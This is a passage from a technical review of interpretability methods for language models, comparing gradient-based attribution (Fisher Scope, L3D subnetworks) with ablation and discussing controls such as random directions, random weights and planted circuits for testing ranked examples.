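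*Fisher Scope* first computes the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the model's final hidden state, which requires only the probabilities and the unembedding. It then finds the direction in which a small change to this state would alter the prediction most. Finally, it uses a single backward pass through the model to measure how strongly each input token can move the state in that direction. A companion method, *Semantic Scope*, uses the gradient of one chosen output token's logit instead.

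To compare the methods, the researchers removed the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens in each text and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models on story passages and German-to-English translation, with 1,000 texts for each task. Fisher Scope and a third variant, which tracks the model's confidence, beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

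Fisher Scope's margin over Semantic Scope, a plain logit gradient, was sometimes small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the stories, the summary score was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.30 for Semantic Scope and −0.26 for random removal, where lower is better. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-1.5B on translation, where Fisher Scope scored −1.38 and Semantic Scope −1.24. A translation often has several acceptable next words, so a score for the whole distribution is more useful there than the logit of one word. The test favours methods that use the correct word, and of these two only Semantic Scope does.

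Integrated gradients did worse than Fisher Scope in most of these comparisons. The version tested starts from an input of all zeros, and Liu and colleagues found that inputs close to zero produce large gradients concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever the text is about. This criticism applies less to the method of Hanna and colleagues, whose path runs between two real sentences. The inputs along that path are still blends, not real sentences.

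Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction of the Fisher information. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten for about 65 per cent, yet using up to 256 directions barely improved the results. The method also drops the strength of the leading direction, which is the same for all the input tokens behind one prediction. Ranking positions requires comparing different predictions, and this strength can differ by orders of magnitude between a confident prediction and an uncertain one. Adapting the method to a component would therefore require restoring the strength or using Var_p(u), which already includes it and needs no leading direction because the component supplies its own.

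## Tests on models whose parts are known

The formulas alone can't show whether a component's highest-ranked positions are the ones where it performs its function. Checking this requires a model in which researchers already know what each part does. Nobody knows this about a language model trained on ordinary text, so the tests use small networks with simple tasks and transformers trained to follow a given program.

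### L3D's toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks. In each network, every input feeds its own computation, and only a few inputs are active in any sample. A good decomposition should therefore contain one subnetwork for each input, or for each group of inputs that always occur together.

| Task | Network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the inputs | 5 inputs, 2 hidden units, 5 outputs | 5, of rank 1 | 19% |
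| Compute linear combinations of the inputs | 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, 10 outputs | 10, of rank 1 | 6.4% |
| The same, with inputs active in groups of five | 30 inputs | 8, of ranks up to 5 | Similar for rank 1 and rank 5 |
| Square each input | 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons, 5 outputs | 5, of rank 2 | 32% |

The reconstruction error is the length of the part of the gradient that the selected subnetworks don't reproduce, divided by the length of the whole gradient.

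The first network must pass five inputs through two hidden units and reconstruct them. Five directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network stores the inputs in overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with directions nearly parallel to those the network uses. Chrisman and colleagues relate the 19 per cent error to interference between inputs that are active together. Some subnetworks pointed the opposite way from the weights they matched, because a direction and its reverse reconstruct gradients equally well. Restoring the signs to L3D's lists of output tokens would therefore show which tokens' logits move together and which move in opposite directions, but the labels "up" and "down" would be arbitrary.

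In the second network, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3. The computations for different inputs now share weights. L3D still found a subnetwork for each input, and multiplying the weights along the strongest path through it gave estimates of the coefficients. These estimates were roughly proportional to the true values (r² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear match). This is the most demanding of the four checks because it compares numbers inside a subnetwork with values the researchers chose.

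The third network has six groups of five independent inputs, and L3D had eight subnetworks available. With rank-3 subnetworks, six matched the groups and two were dead. Without the spare subnetworks, training often got stuck at a poor solution. Each group should need a rank-5 subnetwork because its five inputs are independent, but rank-1 subnetworks reconstructed the gradients almost as well. L3D recovered the number of parts, but the reconstruction error gave little indication of how complex each part was.

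The squaring network is the only one of the four with a strongly nonlinear task. Each of the five subnetworks corresponded to squaring one input. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of the 32 per cent error to L3D retaining only the largest tenth of the coefficients, a setting they used for every model. With five subnetworks, this retains an average of half a subnetwork per sample. They also tried 3, 10 and 15 subnetworks of rank 1. More subnetworks lowered the error, and each live one still corresponded to a single input.

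### Moving the weights along one subnetwork

Chrisman and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs for the superposition network and the squaring network, moved the weights a distance δ along one subnetwork and recorded the change in every output. They ran this test because matching a subnetwork to an input doesn't show what happens when the weights move.

In the superposition network, the output that belonged to the subnetwork changed most, and outputs for samples with overlapping inputs changed slightly. A long enough step switched the computation off completely.

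A network with one input and one hidden unit shows why the right samples can respond to a weight change even when the gradient poorly predicts the size of the response. The network's output is the input times an encoder weight times a decoder weight, and both weights start at 1. A step of length δ that lowers both weights equally reduces each by 0.707 · δ. For an input of 1, the output becomes (1 − 0.707 · δ)², while the gradient predicts 1 − 1.414 · δ. At δ = 0.1 these are 0.864 and 0.859. At δ = 1.414 the step switches the computation off and the true output is 0, but the gradient predicts −1. For an input of 0, the output stays at 0 for any step, and the gradient correctly predicts no change.

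The squaring network is a harder test because its outputs depend on the weights through several nonlinear layers. Moderate steps still changed mainly the relevant outputs. Large steps also affected other samples, though far less than the relevant ones. Moving the weights along two subnetworks at once changed the two outputs mostly independently. The researchers caution that switching off a computation is less straightforward in a network like this than in the superposition network.

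These experiments support L3D's central assumption that gradients taken at a single setting of the weights can identify directions that affect the right samples, even over fairly large steps. They test the two rankings less directly, because the researchers measured changes in outputs but did not compare them with impact scores.

### What the toy models leave out

Inputs in the toy models are so sparse that the models rarely perform several computations at once. The reported sparsity is 0.05. If this is the probability that an input is active, only about 2 per cent of samples in a five-input network have more than one active input. A language model, by contrast, has to handle grammar, names and plot at the same time to produce a sentence in a story.

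Chrisman and colleagues also knew how many parts to expect. With only three subnetworks for the squaring network, each one still matched a single input, but two of the five computations had no subnetwork. Someone who saw only those three clean results would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing. Similarly, clear lists for a language model's subnetworks are not evidence that the decomposition is complete.

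Three of the four networks are linear in their inputs, apart from a simple cut-off at zero. All four also use squared error in place of KL divergence. Leaving aside normalisation, the slope of the squared error is

2 · Σ (f(j) − r(j)) · u(j), with the sum running over the outputs j.

This has the same form as the slope of KL(r ‖ p), with outputs in place of probabilities. But the toy outputs don't pass through a softmax, so tests on these models can't show how well L3D handles word fragments with almost no probability or shifts common to all logits.

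Success on toy models also doesn't show whether gradients or ablation work better, since methods based on each have succeeded there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an earlier method that splits a model's weights into components. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, because testing every ablation would take too much compute. The paper checked the method on one toy model by removing random combinations of the components it rated inactive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradients with a learned estimate of how far each component can be ablated, and it too recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including a superposition network. The ablation-based method still needed strengthening before it was used on a whole language model, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) added a search for the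 most damaging combinations of ablations, which random sampling can miss.

### Transformers with a planted circuit

A closer test uses transformers whose *circuit* (the set of heads, MLPs and connections that carry out a task) the researchers have specified in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 such models in *InterpBench*. Of these, 85 are each based on a short program that the tool Tracr can compile into a transformer. Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to follow the same programs.

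The training method uses activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. If the component is in the circuit, the swap must change the model's output exactly as the corresponding swap changes the program's output; otherwise, it must leave the output unchanged. Training continued until the 16 models used in the main evaluation met both conditions on all validation inputs.

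Models whose parts are known can be used to test ablation scores. Replacing activations with values from other inputs separated circuit components from the rest almost perfectly, but the models had been trained to produce this result. Replacing activations with their average worked nearly as well, although the models had not been trained for it. For components outside the circuit, it never changed more than 9 per cent of outputs. Setting activations to zero was unreliable. In one model, half the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75 per cent of outputs when zeroed. In another, zeroing the circuit's components changed no outputs, while zeroing one component outside it changed 10 per cent.

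Gupta and colleagues also tested five classification tasks, measuring the KL divergence from the correct answer before and after swapping activations. Circuit components again stood out clearly, although their scores varied more in these models, whose training had required the right answer but not exact probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues then tested methods that rank the connections between components. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough, did better than plain attribution patching. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The models' gradients were very small, which they suggest may be a result of training to perfect accuracy.

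For the classification tasks, the slope formula supports this explanation. The plain gradient method differentiated the loss against the correct answer, so r puts all its probability on that answer. When the model is nearly certain of the correct answer, every difference p(t) − r(t) is close to zero. L3D's random references avoid this problem, so the poor result for plain gradients is weaker evidence against L3D than it first appears.

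For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model with a planted circuit. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that occurs only once. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

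| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of each connection | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients for each connection | 0.71 and 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients for whole components | 0.62 |

The ranges come from different replacement values and different versions of integrated gradients. Rankings of whole components are at a disadvantage because selecting a component also selects all its outgoing connections, including any that the circuit doesn't use.

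Activation patching, which measures each connection's effect exactly, surprisingly scored far below its gradient approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several together. Noise from a small sample would normally pull a score towards 0.5, so the score of 0.28 may have a more systematic cause. But random scores averaged 0.44 over three draws, which suggests that chance considerably affects results from this one model and that small differences in the table mean little.

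Plain gradients did much better here than in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. One likely reason is that the two groups differentiated different quantities. MIB uses the difference between two answers' logits, whose slope doesn't vanish when the model becomes certain. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

Most of MIB uses ordinary trained models, whose true circuits are unknown. For these models, it scores a ranking by how well the top connections alone reproduce the model's behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a method that learns its scores ranks first on the public leaderboard, with results averaged over four ordinary models. This shows that the selected connections are sufficient for the task, which is weaker evidence than recovering a planted circuit.

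### A small transformer with every weight described

A third approach is to train a small model normally and then work out what all its weights do. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does this for a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the model identifies the current bracket, counts how many brackets are still open and determines whether the sequence has been valid so far. Different heads track the number of open brackets, match the kinds of bracket and store information about earlier errors.

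Ablation ranked the eight heads sensibly. Removing the head that tracks depth raised the loss by 23, more than removing any other head. Removing either of two heads in the second layer raised it by less than 0.0001. Those two heads had weights about as large as those of heads the model uses, so a ranking by weight size would not have shown how little they affect the loss.

Gradient scores did much worse. McCann used attribution patching to predict how the loss would change if each of ten components had its activation replaced by its average, then made each replacement and measured the change. The correlations between predicted and measured changes in five training runs were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585. McCann attributes the failure to convergence, because near a minimum of the loss the gradient is small and noisy, while the effect of a large change depends mostly on curvature.

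McCann describes the scores as anti-correlated with the measured effects in three runs. With only ten components, a correlation needs to be about 0.63 in size to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, and only one run comes that close. The five correlations average −0.07, so a safer reading is that the gradient carried little reliable information about the ablation effects. The runs are not fully independent, because four of them reused the first run's trained input and output weights.

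Integrated gradients with 32 steps raised the correlation above 0.9995 in every run. An accurate calculation must produce a correlation this high, because the gradients along the whole path from one activation to the other add up to the measured change. As McCann acknowledges, the result is a check on the numerical method, not evidence about the mechanism. The same comparison on Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, gave correlations of 0.05 for the plain gradient and 0.98 for integrated gradients, but it covered only six layers and eight short texts.

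The specification is also a weaker check than a planted circuit, because it necessarily matches the model it describes. McCann had intended to compile one from a program but didn't have access to Tracr, so the specification is the first run's own trained weights with labels for their roles. A more independent test used the first run to predict the effect of ablating components in the other four, after aligning their weights as closely as possible. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, even though the runs produced nearly the same outputs. Two models can therefore perform the same task while depending on corresponding components to different degrees.

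L3D's random references also avoid the shrinking slope of the training loss, but curvature remains a problem. A component can still have a low impact score if its importance appears only after a large change.

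## Reading the ranked lists of a trained language model

Chrisman and colleagues decomposed the story model TinyStories-8M, a transformer with about eight million parameters. Unlike with the toy networks, they could not check its subnetworks against a known answer, so they read the two ranked lists instead.

To save memory and time, they decomposed a single attention block. They chose attention because extracting features from it with sparse autoencoders has been difficult, and they wanted a middle layer so that the subnetworks would not correspond too closely to either the current token or the next-token prediction. Which layer they used is unclear, because the main text gives block 7 but the appendix lists parameters from layer h.4. The two numbers were probably swapped, since for an image classifier in the same paper the text gives block 4 and the appendix lists layer 7.

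The reconstruction error was 40 per cent, higher than for any of the toy networks. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that 100 subnetworks may have been too few. All 100 were active, whereas 40 per cent of the image classifier's subnetworks were dead. The image classifier had a lower error, 23 per cent, but many of its subnetworks seemed harder to interpret, so a low error does not guarantee readable lists.

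The ranking used 10,000 texts containing 160,000 positions, and the published list for each subnetwork shows the top five. Chrisman and colleagues judged that most subnetworks corresponded to something a person could interpret, such as a word pair, a point of grammar or the subject of an earlier part of the sentence. They did not count or score these interpretations and left the annotation to their readers.

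### Four subnetworks

| Subnetwork | Share of inputs that use it | Last word at the five top positions | Top output token at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.3% | "Thank" (five times) | "you" (five times) |
| 8 | 6.7% | "did" (four times), "does" | "not" (five times) |
| 21 | 9.4% | "the" (five times) | "hospital", "couch", "swings", "phone", "ball" |
| 76 | 41.1% | "books", "park" (three times), "wanted" | "in", a comma (twice), "with", "to" |

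The five highest impact scores for subnetwork 59 all fall on "Thank", and the logit it affects most there is that of "you". The lists don't establish that the subnetwork completes "Thank you". All five positions come just after an opening quotation mark, so it might also respond to the start of a speech. The lists also don't show what it does at the other 159,995 positions.

The share of inputs gives a hint about those other positions, but the L3D paper does not specify whether an "input" is one position or a whole 16-token text. If it is a position, training used the subnetwork about once every 43 tokens. "Thank" can hardly be that common in children's stories, so the subnetwork would have to do other things too. If it is a text, training used the subnetwork about once every 700 tokens, and "Thank" alone might account for that.

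None of the other 99 subnetworks has a top position that ends in "Thank", which does favour the simple interpretation. The model is nearly certain of the next word after "Thank", and such positions can score high for any component. If this were the only reason for the ranking, "Thank" should also appear at the top of other lists.

Five examples are too few to tell whether subnetwork 8 responds to negation or perhaps to excuses, although its list looks just as clear. Three of the five positions are in direct speech, and two of those follow an apology, as in "I'm sorry, mushroom. I did". Other subnetworks also have almost the same list.

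In subnetwork 21 the last word is always "the", but the output tokens change with the sentence. After a sentence about people who were hurt and "went to the", they are "hospital", "doctor", "nurse", "car" and "pool". After one about an old lady who "talked on the", they begin with "phone", "telephone" and "cellphone". The subnetwork may carry information from earlier words, such as "hurt", to the position where the model must choose a noun, since attention can do this. The lists don't establish this, because a list of the most likely next words might look much the same, and many other parts of the model could affect the logits of those words.

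Two additions to the table would help separate these possibilities. The first is the model's probability for each output token, which would show whether the list just contains the tokens the model already predicts. The second is the average size of each token's logit gradient over all 100 subnetworks at that position. If the gradient for "hospital" is large for most of them, its place at the top reveals little about subnetwork 21. A researcher could also change "hurt" to "hungry" and see whether the words for medical help drop out of the list.

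Subnetwork 76 is the hardest of the four to name. Every snippet mentions playing or a toy, but those are common subjects in stories for small children. Four of the five positions fall where a sentence could end or continue, and the output tokens are mostly commas, conjunctions and prepositions. The full stop, an obvious candidate after "in the park", is missing from all five rows. The subnetwork could still affect the full stop's probability, which would fall if the logits of "and", "with" and the comma rose.

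### Word fragments among the output tokens

After "you", the lists for subnetwork 59 continue with tokens such as "ptions", "opes" and "bolts". After "Ben shook his", the list for subnetwork 18 is "head", "izing", "Warning", "iated" and "alking". As explained earlier, such fragments suggest that L3D differentiates logits rather than probabilities.

In the full list, fragments are common where the model has one obvious continuation, as after "Thank", "Once upon" and "did", but rare in the rows for subnetwork 21, where several nouns would fit. The score ignores probability, so the difference must come from how the subnetworks act on the logits. When several words compete, a subnetwork may act on the whole group. After "Thank", only one word is sensible, but the table lists five tokens, so the other four may be tokens whose logits happen to respond to the same direction.

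The token "ptions" supports this explanation. It appears in all five rows for subnetwork 59 although the texts differ, so it seems to be a by-product of the subnetwork's direction rather than of the sentence. Printing the size of each gradient would show whether "ptions" responds nearly as strongly as "you" or much less strongly. Without those sizes, a reader naming the subnetwork has good reason to ignore the fragments, but less reason to assume that the subnetwork affects only "you".

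### Several subnetworks with nearly the same list

The pattern of "did" followed by "not" also dominates the lists for subnetworks 19, 63, 65 and 97. Across these four and subnetwork 8, 23 of the 25 top positions end in "did", "do" or "does" and have "not" as the top output token. Some texts appear in more than one list, such as a sentence about Sara and the onions she had to pick for dinner, which is in the lists for both 63 and 65.

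These five subnetworks may have different roles that five examples are too few to show. They may also be parts of a single mechanism, or they may score high after "did" only because the gradient there is large. A researcher could check by comparing their impact scores at every position that follows "did". If the scores rise and fall together, there is little reason to give the subnetworks different names. If each scores high with different subjects or kinds of sentence, those differences would make better labels than "did not".

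The phrase "From that" fills all ten places in the lists for subnetworks 0 and 81, with "day" as the top output token each time. It also fills four of the five places for subnetwork 61, but with "moment", "night", "morning" and "time" as the output tokens. Here the second list separates subnetworks that the first list would have grouped together. Their effects on the prediction could still be similar, since raising the logits of all the alternatives makes "day" less likely, as lowering its own logit would.

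Ranked lists can also contain repeats. The five top positions for subnetwork 73 all come from the same three-token snippet, "a time,", and have the same five output tokens in the same order. A transformer's prediction depends only on the tokens so far, so these five rows amount to one observation. The snippets for subnetwork 34 all appear blank and also have identical output tokens. Keeping only one of the positions whose snippets end in the same four tokens, say, would make room for more varied examples.

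Some passages also rank high for many subnetworks. The line "found you!" and the sentence after it, about a friend called Tim, appear in the lists for five subnetworks. If the 500 places in the full list were filled at random from the 10,000 texts, hardly any text would appear even three times. Such a passage probably has an unusually large gradient, which raises every subnetwork's score on it. Dividing each score by the length of the gradient, as suggested earlier, would reduce this advantage.

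### Ten rows out of a hundred

The main table in the L3D paper shows ten subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues call "cherry-picked", and the appendix lists all 100. The main table underrepresents the subnetworks that were active most often during training. Only one of the ten, subnetwork 76, was active on more than 11 per cent of inputs, compared with 31 of the full 100. Those 31 account for 56 per cent of all uses.

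Some of the busy subnetworks have clear lists, including 65, which is one of the "did not" group. Others, such as subnetwork 93, which is active on 16 per cent of inputs, do not. Its positions include "splash in the big p", "saw her" and "He misses Ben a", and its output tokens range from "uddle" to "little" and "long". A reader could invent a theme for these, but the lists show no clear one.

The usual remedy is to choose subnetworks at random, give their lists to readers who do not know where the lists came from, and report how many the readers could interpret. Some of the lists should be decoys made from random positions, because people also find patterns in those.

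The top five positions also represent a subnetwork like 59 better than one like 76. If each input is one position and subnetwork 76 was active as often on the ranking texts as in training, it would have been active at about 66,000 of the 160,000 positions, and the five most extreme may have little in common with the rest. A fairer display would show positions from several levels of impact score, including some near zero. In a stricter test, a reader would use a written description of the subnetwork to predict which unseen positions have high scores.

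### How easily patterns appear

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often people find patterns in top-ranked examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took neurons from the last layer of BERT, a language model that produces a vector for a whole sentence, and listed the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear interpretation, but none held for the other datasets. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

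The annotators also looked at random directions in the vector space and at randomly chosen sentences. Two people judged each list without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

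Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.

They also found that a few unusual sentences dominated the rankings, much as some passages recur in L3D's lists. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences farthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these sentences, so removing outliers would not be enough of a control on its own.

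Some directions may still be meaningful. For 1.9 per cent of the combinations of neuron and common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as activation increased, which would almost never happen by chance. But between 23 and 30 per cent of combinations had such a trend in a single dataset, so most of those trends did not hold in all four.

L3D ranks positions by their effect on the output, while Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by activation, but the same kind of illusion could still arise. Positions after "Once upon" have similar gradients, so a random direction in parameter space that scores high on one of them will tend to score high on the rest. Its list would look coherent even though training had not selected the direction. Chrisman and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which is the most important gap in the evidence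 for their lists.

If a reader found patterns in 100 lists of random positions at the 14 per cent rate for random sentences, about 14 lists would seem meaningful, enough to choose ten favourites and fill the main table. The patterns in L3D's lists are much stronger than those expected in random lists, since five random positions would almost never all end in "Thank". The calculation applies better to loose themes, such as the mentions of play in subnetwork 76.

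All of L3D's examples come from the collection of stories the model was trained on. Another useful check would be to test whether subnetwork 21 still selects nouns after "the" in stories by human authors or in simple non-fiction. A failure there would need careful interpretation, because a model this small may predict unfamiliar text badly for many reasons.

### Models with random weights

Another control is to apply the same method to an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

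To score the features automatically, they had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they also replaced the trained model's input vector for each token with a new random vector every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which it still has in a model with random weights.

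Heap and colleagues therefore used *entropy* to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. Features of random models tended to have low entropy at every layer, while features of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

The same measure can describe L3D's top positions. With the five positions weighted equally, the last words have an entropy of 0 bits for subnetworks 59 and 21, 0.7 bits for subnetwork 8 and 1.4 bits for subnetwork 76. The maximum for five positions is 2.3 bits. Subnetwork 21's output tokens change with the earlier words, which suggests that it is less simple than subnetwork 59 despite having the same entropy. The list of output tokens can therefore show a dependence on context that a ranking of positions misses.

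The output tokens also partly protect L3D from the problem that Heap and colleagues found. A random model would favour "you" after "Thank" only by chance, so that row must reflect something the story model learned. But the row cannot establish that this learning is in subnetwork 59, or even in the attention block that L3D decomposed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a wider range of controls that could address this. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reproduces the problem with a randomly initialised BERT, where many uncorrected correlations between activations and the sentiment of film reviews seemed significant. Its controls include randomising the whole model or one block, rotating the activations at random and using an early training checkpoint.

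An especially informative test for L3D would be to randomise the weights of the decomposed attention block, leave the rest of the story model unchanged and run L3D again. If a subnetwork with "Thank" and "you" still appeared, the pattern would not depend on what that block had learned. Running L3D on an early checkpoint would show whether the subnetwork appears before or after the model learns the phrase.

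*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses the problem of testing many hypotheses at once. Suppose a researcher scores each of L3D's 100 lists for coherence and compares the scores with those of lists from random directions. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five subnetworks would pass by chance. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 per cent, which requires at least 1,999 random directions. This is practical because each extra direction needs only a dot product.

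### Random directions inside a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction each feature adds to the activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move during training only within a limited angle of its random starting point.

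They tested these variants on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. In their interpretability test, a language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 100 other texts into those that activated the feature and those that did not. The mild variant scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5.

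This comparison is less damaging than it first appears. The mild variant allowed directions to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a direction that started at right angles to a real feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The directions were therefore not very random by the end. The test also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and this variant's encoder was fully trained. The variant with a random encoder is the stricter comparison for lists of top texts. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, but that is still enough to supply many convincing examples because the autoencoder had more than 70,000 features.

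L3D's input vectors correspond to the encoder and its output vectors to the decoder. To test the ranking of positions, a researcher could freeze the input vectors at random low-rank values, train the output vectors, and mix the resulting lists with L3D's real lists. Freezing the output vectors instead would test the ranking of output tokens. Untrained random vectors would be a weaker control, since they might do worse than L3D merely because training adapts to the gradients in some general way.

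Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. One of these designs used BatchTopK, which L3D also uses to choose which coefficients to keep. L3D differs in that it had only 100 subnetworks in a space of some 260,000 dimensions. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat an acceptable reconstruction error as evidence that the directions are right.

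### Testing descriptions based on output tokens

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, carried out the closest published test of L3D's second list. They compared three sources of information about neurons and learned features:

- *MaxAct* uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding and takes the output tokens at the top and bottom of the result.
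- *TokenChange* sets the feature to a high value, runs the model on 32 random texts and takes the output tokens whose logits change most on average.

A language model turned each list into a short description. TokenChange is the most similar to L3D's list of output tokens, since both measure how logits respond through all later layers. TokenChange makes a large change instead of an infinitesimal one. It also averages over positions, so it could not produce separate rows for "hospital" and "phone".

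To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued neutral openings such as "I think". They did the same for two random features, choosing the strength each time so that the model's predictions moved by a fixed KL divergence. Another language model then read the three sets of texts and tried to pick the one that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

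For learned features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from top texts succeeded in 49 per cent of cases. Descriptions from VocabProj succeeded in 57 per cent and those from TokenChange in 55 per cent, each with a margin of about 2 points. Output tokens therefore contain information about a feature's effect that its top texts lack. These scores are modest, since the judge had only three options and still chose wrongly more than four times in ten. Scores were lower for features in MLP layers, where even the best combinations of methods reached 45 to 50 per cent.

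Top texts were generally better for predicting what activates a feature, and combining all three sources usually worked best. One feature responded to texts about business competition and promoted words about war. Its likely role is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader would not guess from either list alone. In a manual comparison of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both kinds of test, the descriptions from top texts and from output tokens were similar for 41 per cent of features and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. L3D's tables will therefore probably include some pairs of lists that seem unrelated, and one list being easier to interpret is not a reason to discard the other.

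Researchers can also use output tokens to write new test texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output tokens of features that had seemed dead because no text in a large collection activated them. The prompts activated 62 per cent of these features in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent in MLP layers. For L3D, a researcher could write new sentences around "hospital" or "phone" and check whether subnetwork 21 has a high impact score where its lists would lead us to expect one.

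This method has limits that also apply to L3D. It cannot easily describe a component that tracks something without a natural word for it, such as a token's place in the sentence. It did not distinguish words that a feature promotes from words that it suppresses. The steering test was noisy, and the descriptions depended on the wording of the prompt to the language model.

A similar test for L3D would move the story model's weights in both directions along a subnetwork and generate text after each move. It would do the same for two random directions of equal rank, with steps that change the predictions by the same KL divergence. A reader would then try to match the texts to the description without knowing which direction produced each one. Chrisman and colleagues moved weights this way only in their toy networks. For subnetwork 59, the test should use openings that contain "Thank", because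 a change that affects only the word after "Thank" would not appear in a story without that word.

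## Removing a component and measuring the divergence

Ablation can rank positions without L3D's reference texts or a gradient. But the ranking depends on what replaces the component, and later layers can hide part of the effect.

### Two runs on the same text

The procedure for a head, neuron or learned feature has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record its probabilities p at every position.
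2. Run it again on the same tokens, replacing the component's output with a fixed or sampled value wherever it occurs. Record the new probabilities q.
3. Compute KL(p ‖ q) at each position.
4. Sort the positions by this divergence and keep the highest.
5. At each of them, subtract p from q for every output token. List the largest gains and the largest losses separately.

Listing gains and losses separately shows whether each token's probability rose or fell, which L3D's tables omit. But a gain doesn't prove that the component was suppressing that token, because when one token loses probability, others must gain it.

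As with L3D's subnetworks, a high divergence at one token may come from the component's output at an earlier token. To find which one, the experimenter can replace the component's output at one position at a time and measure the divergence at all later positions. For a text of 100 tokens, this takes 100 ablated runs instead of one.

Both runs must use the same tokens, even if the model writes the text itself. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had the intact model answer a prompt, then fed that answer to the ablated model and computed the divergence at each token. If each model had continued its own answer, the texts would have differed after one early change in wording, and later comparisons would have mixed the effect of the ablation with the effect of the new wording. But a model's own answer consists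 mostly of words to which it gave a high probability, so this method provides little information about components that matter when a prediction is wrong.

### How the divergence divides among output tokens

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the top output tokens before and after ablations in Gemma-2-2B. One prompt gives the capitals of three countries and ends with "The capital city of Nigeria is". The table shows how removing a group of learned features associated with capital cities affected three tokens. The terms in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

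| Output token | Before | After | Term in KL(before ‖ after) | Term in KL(after ‖ before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuja | 85% | 3.4% | 2.74 | −0.11 |
| Lagos | 11% | 17% | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nigeria | 0.29% | 7.1% | −0.01 | 0.23 |

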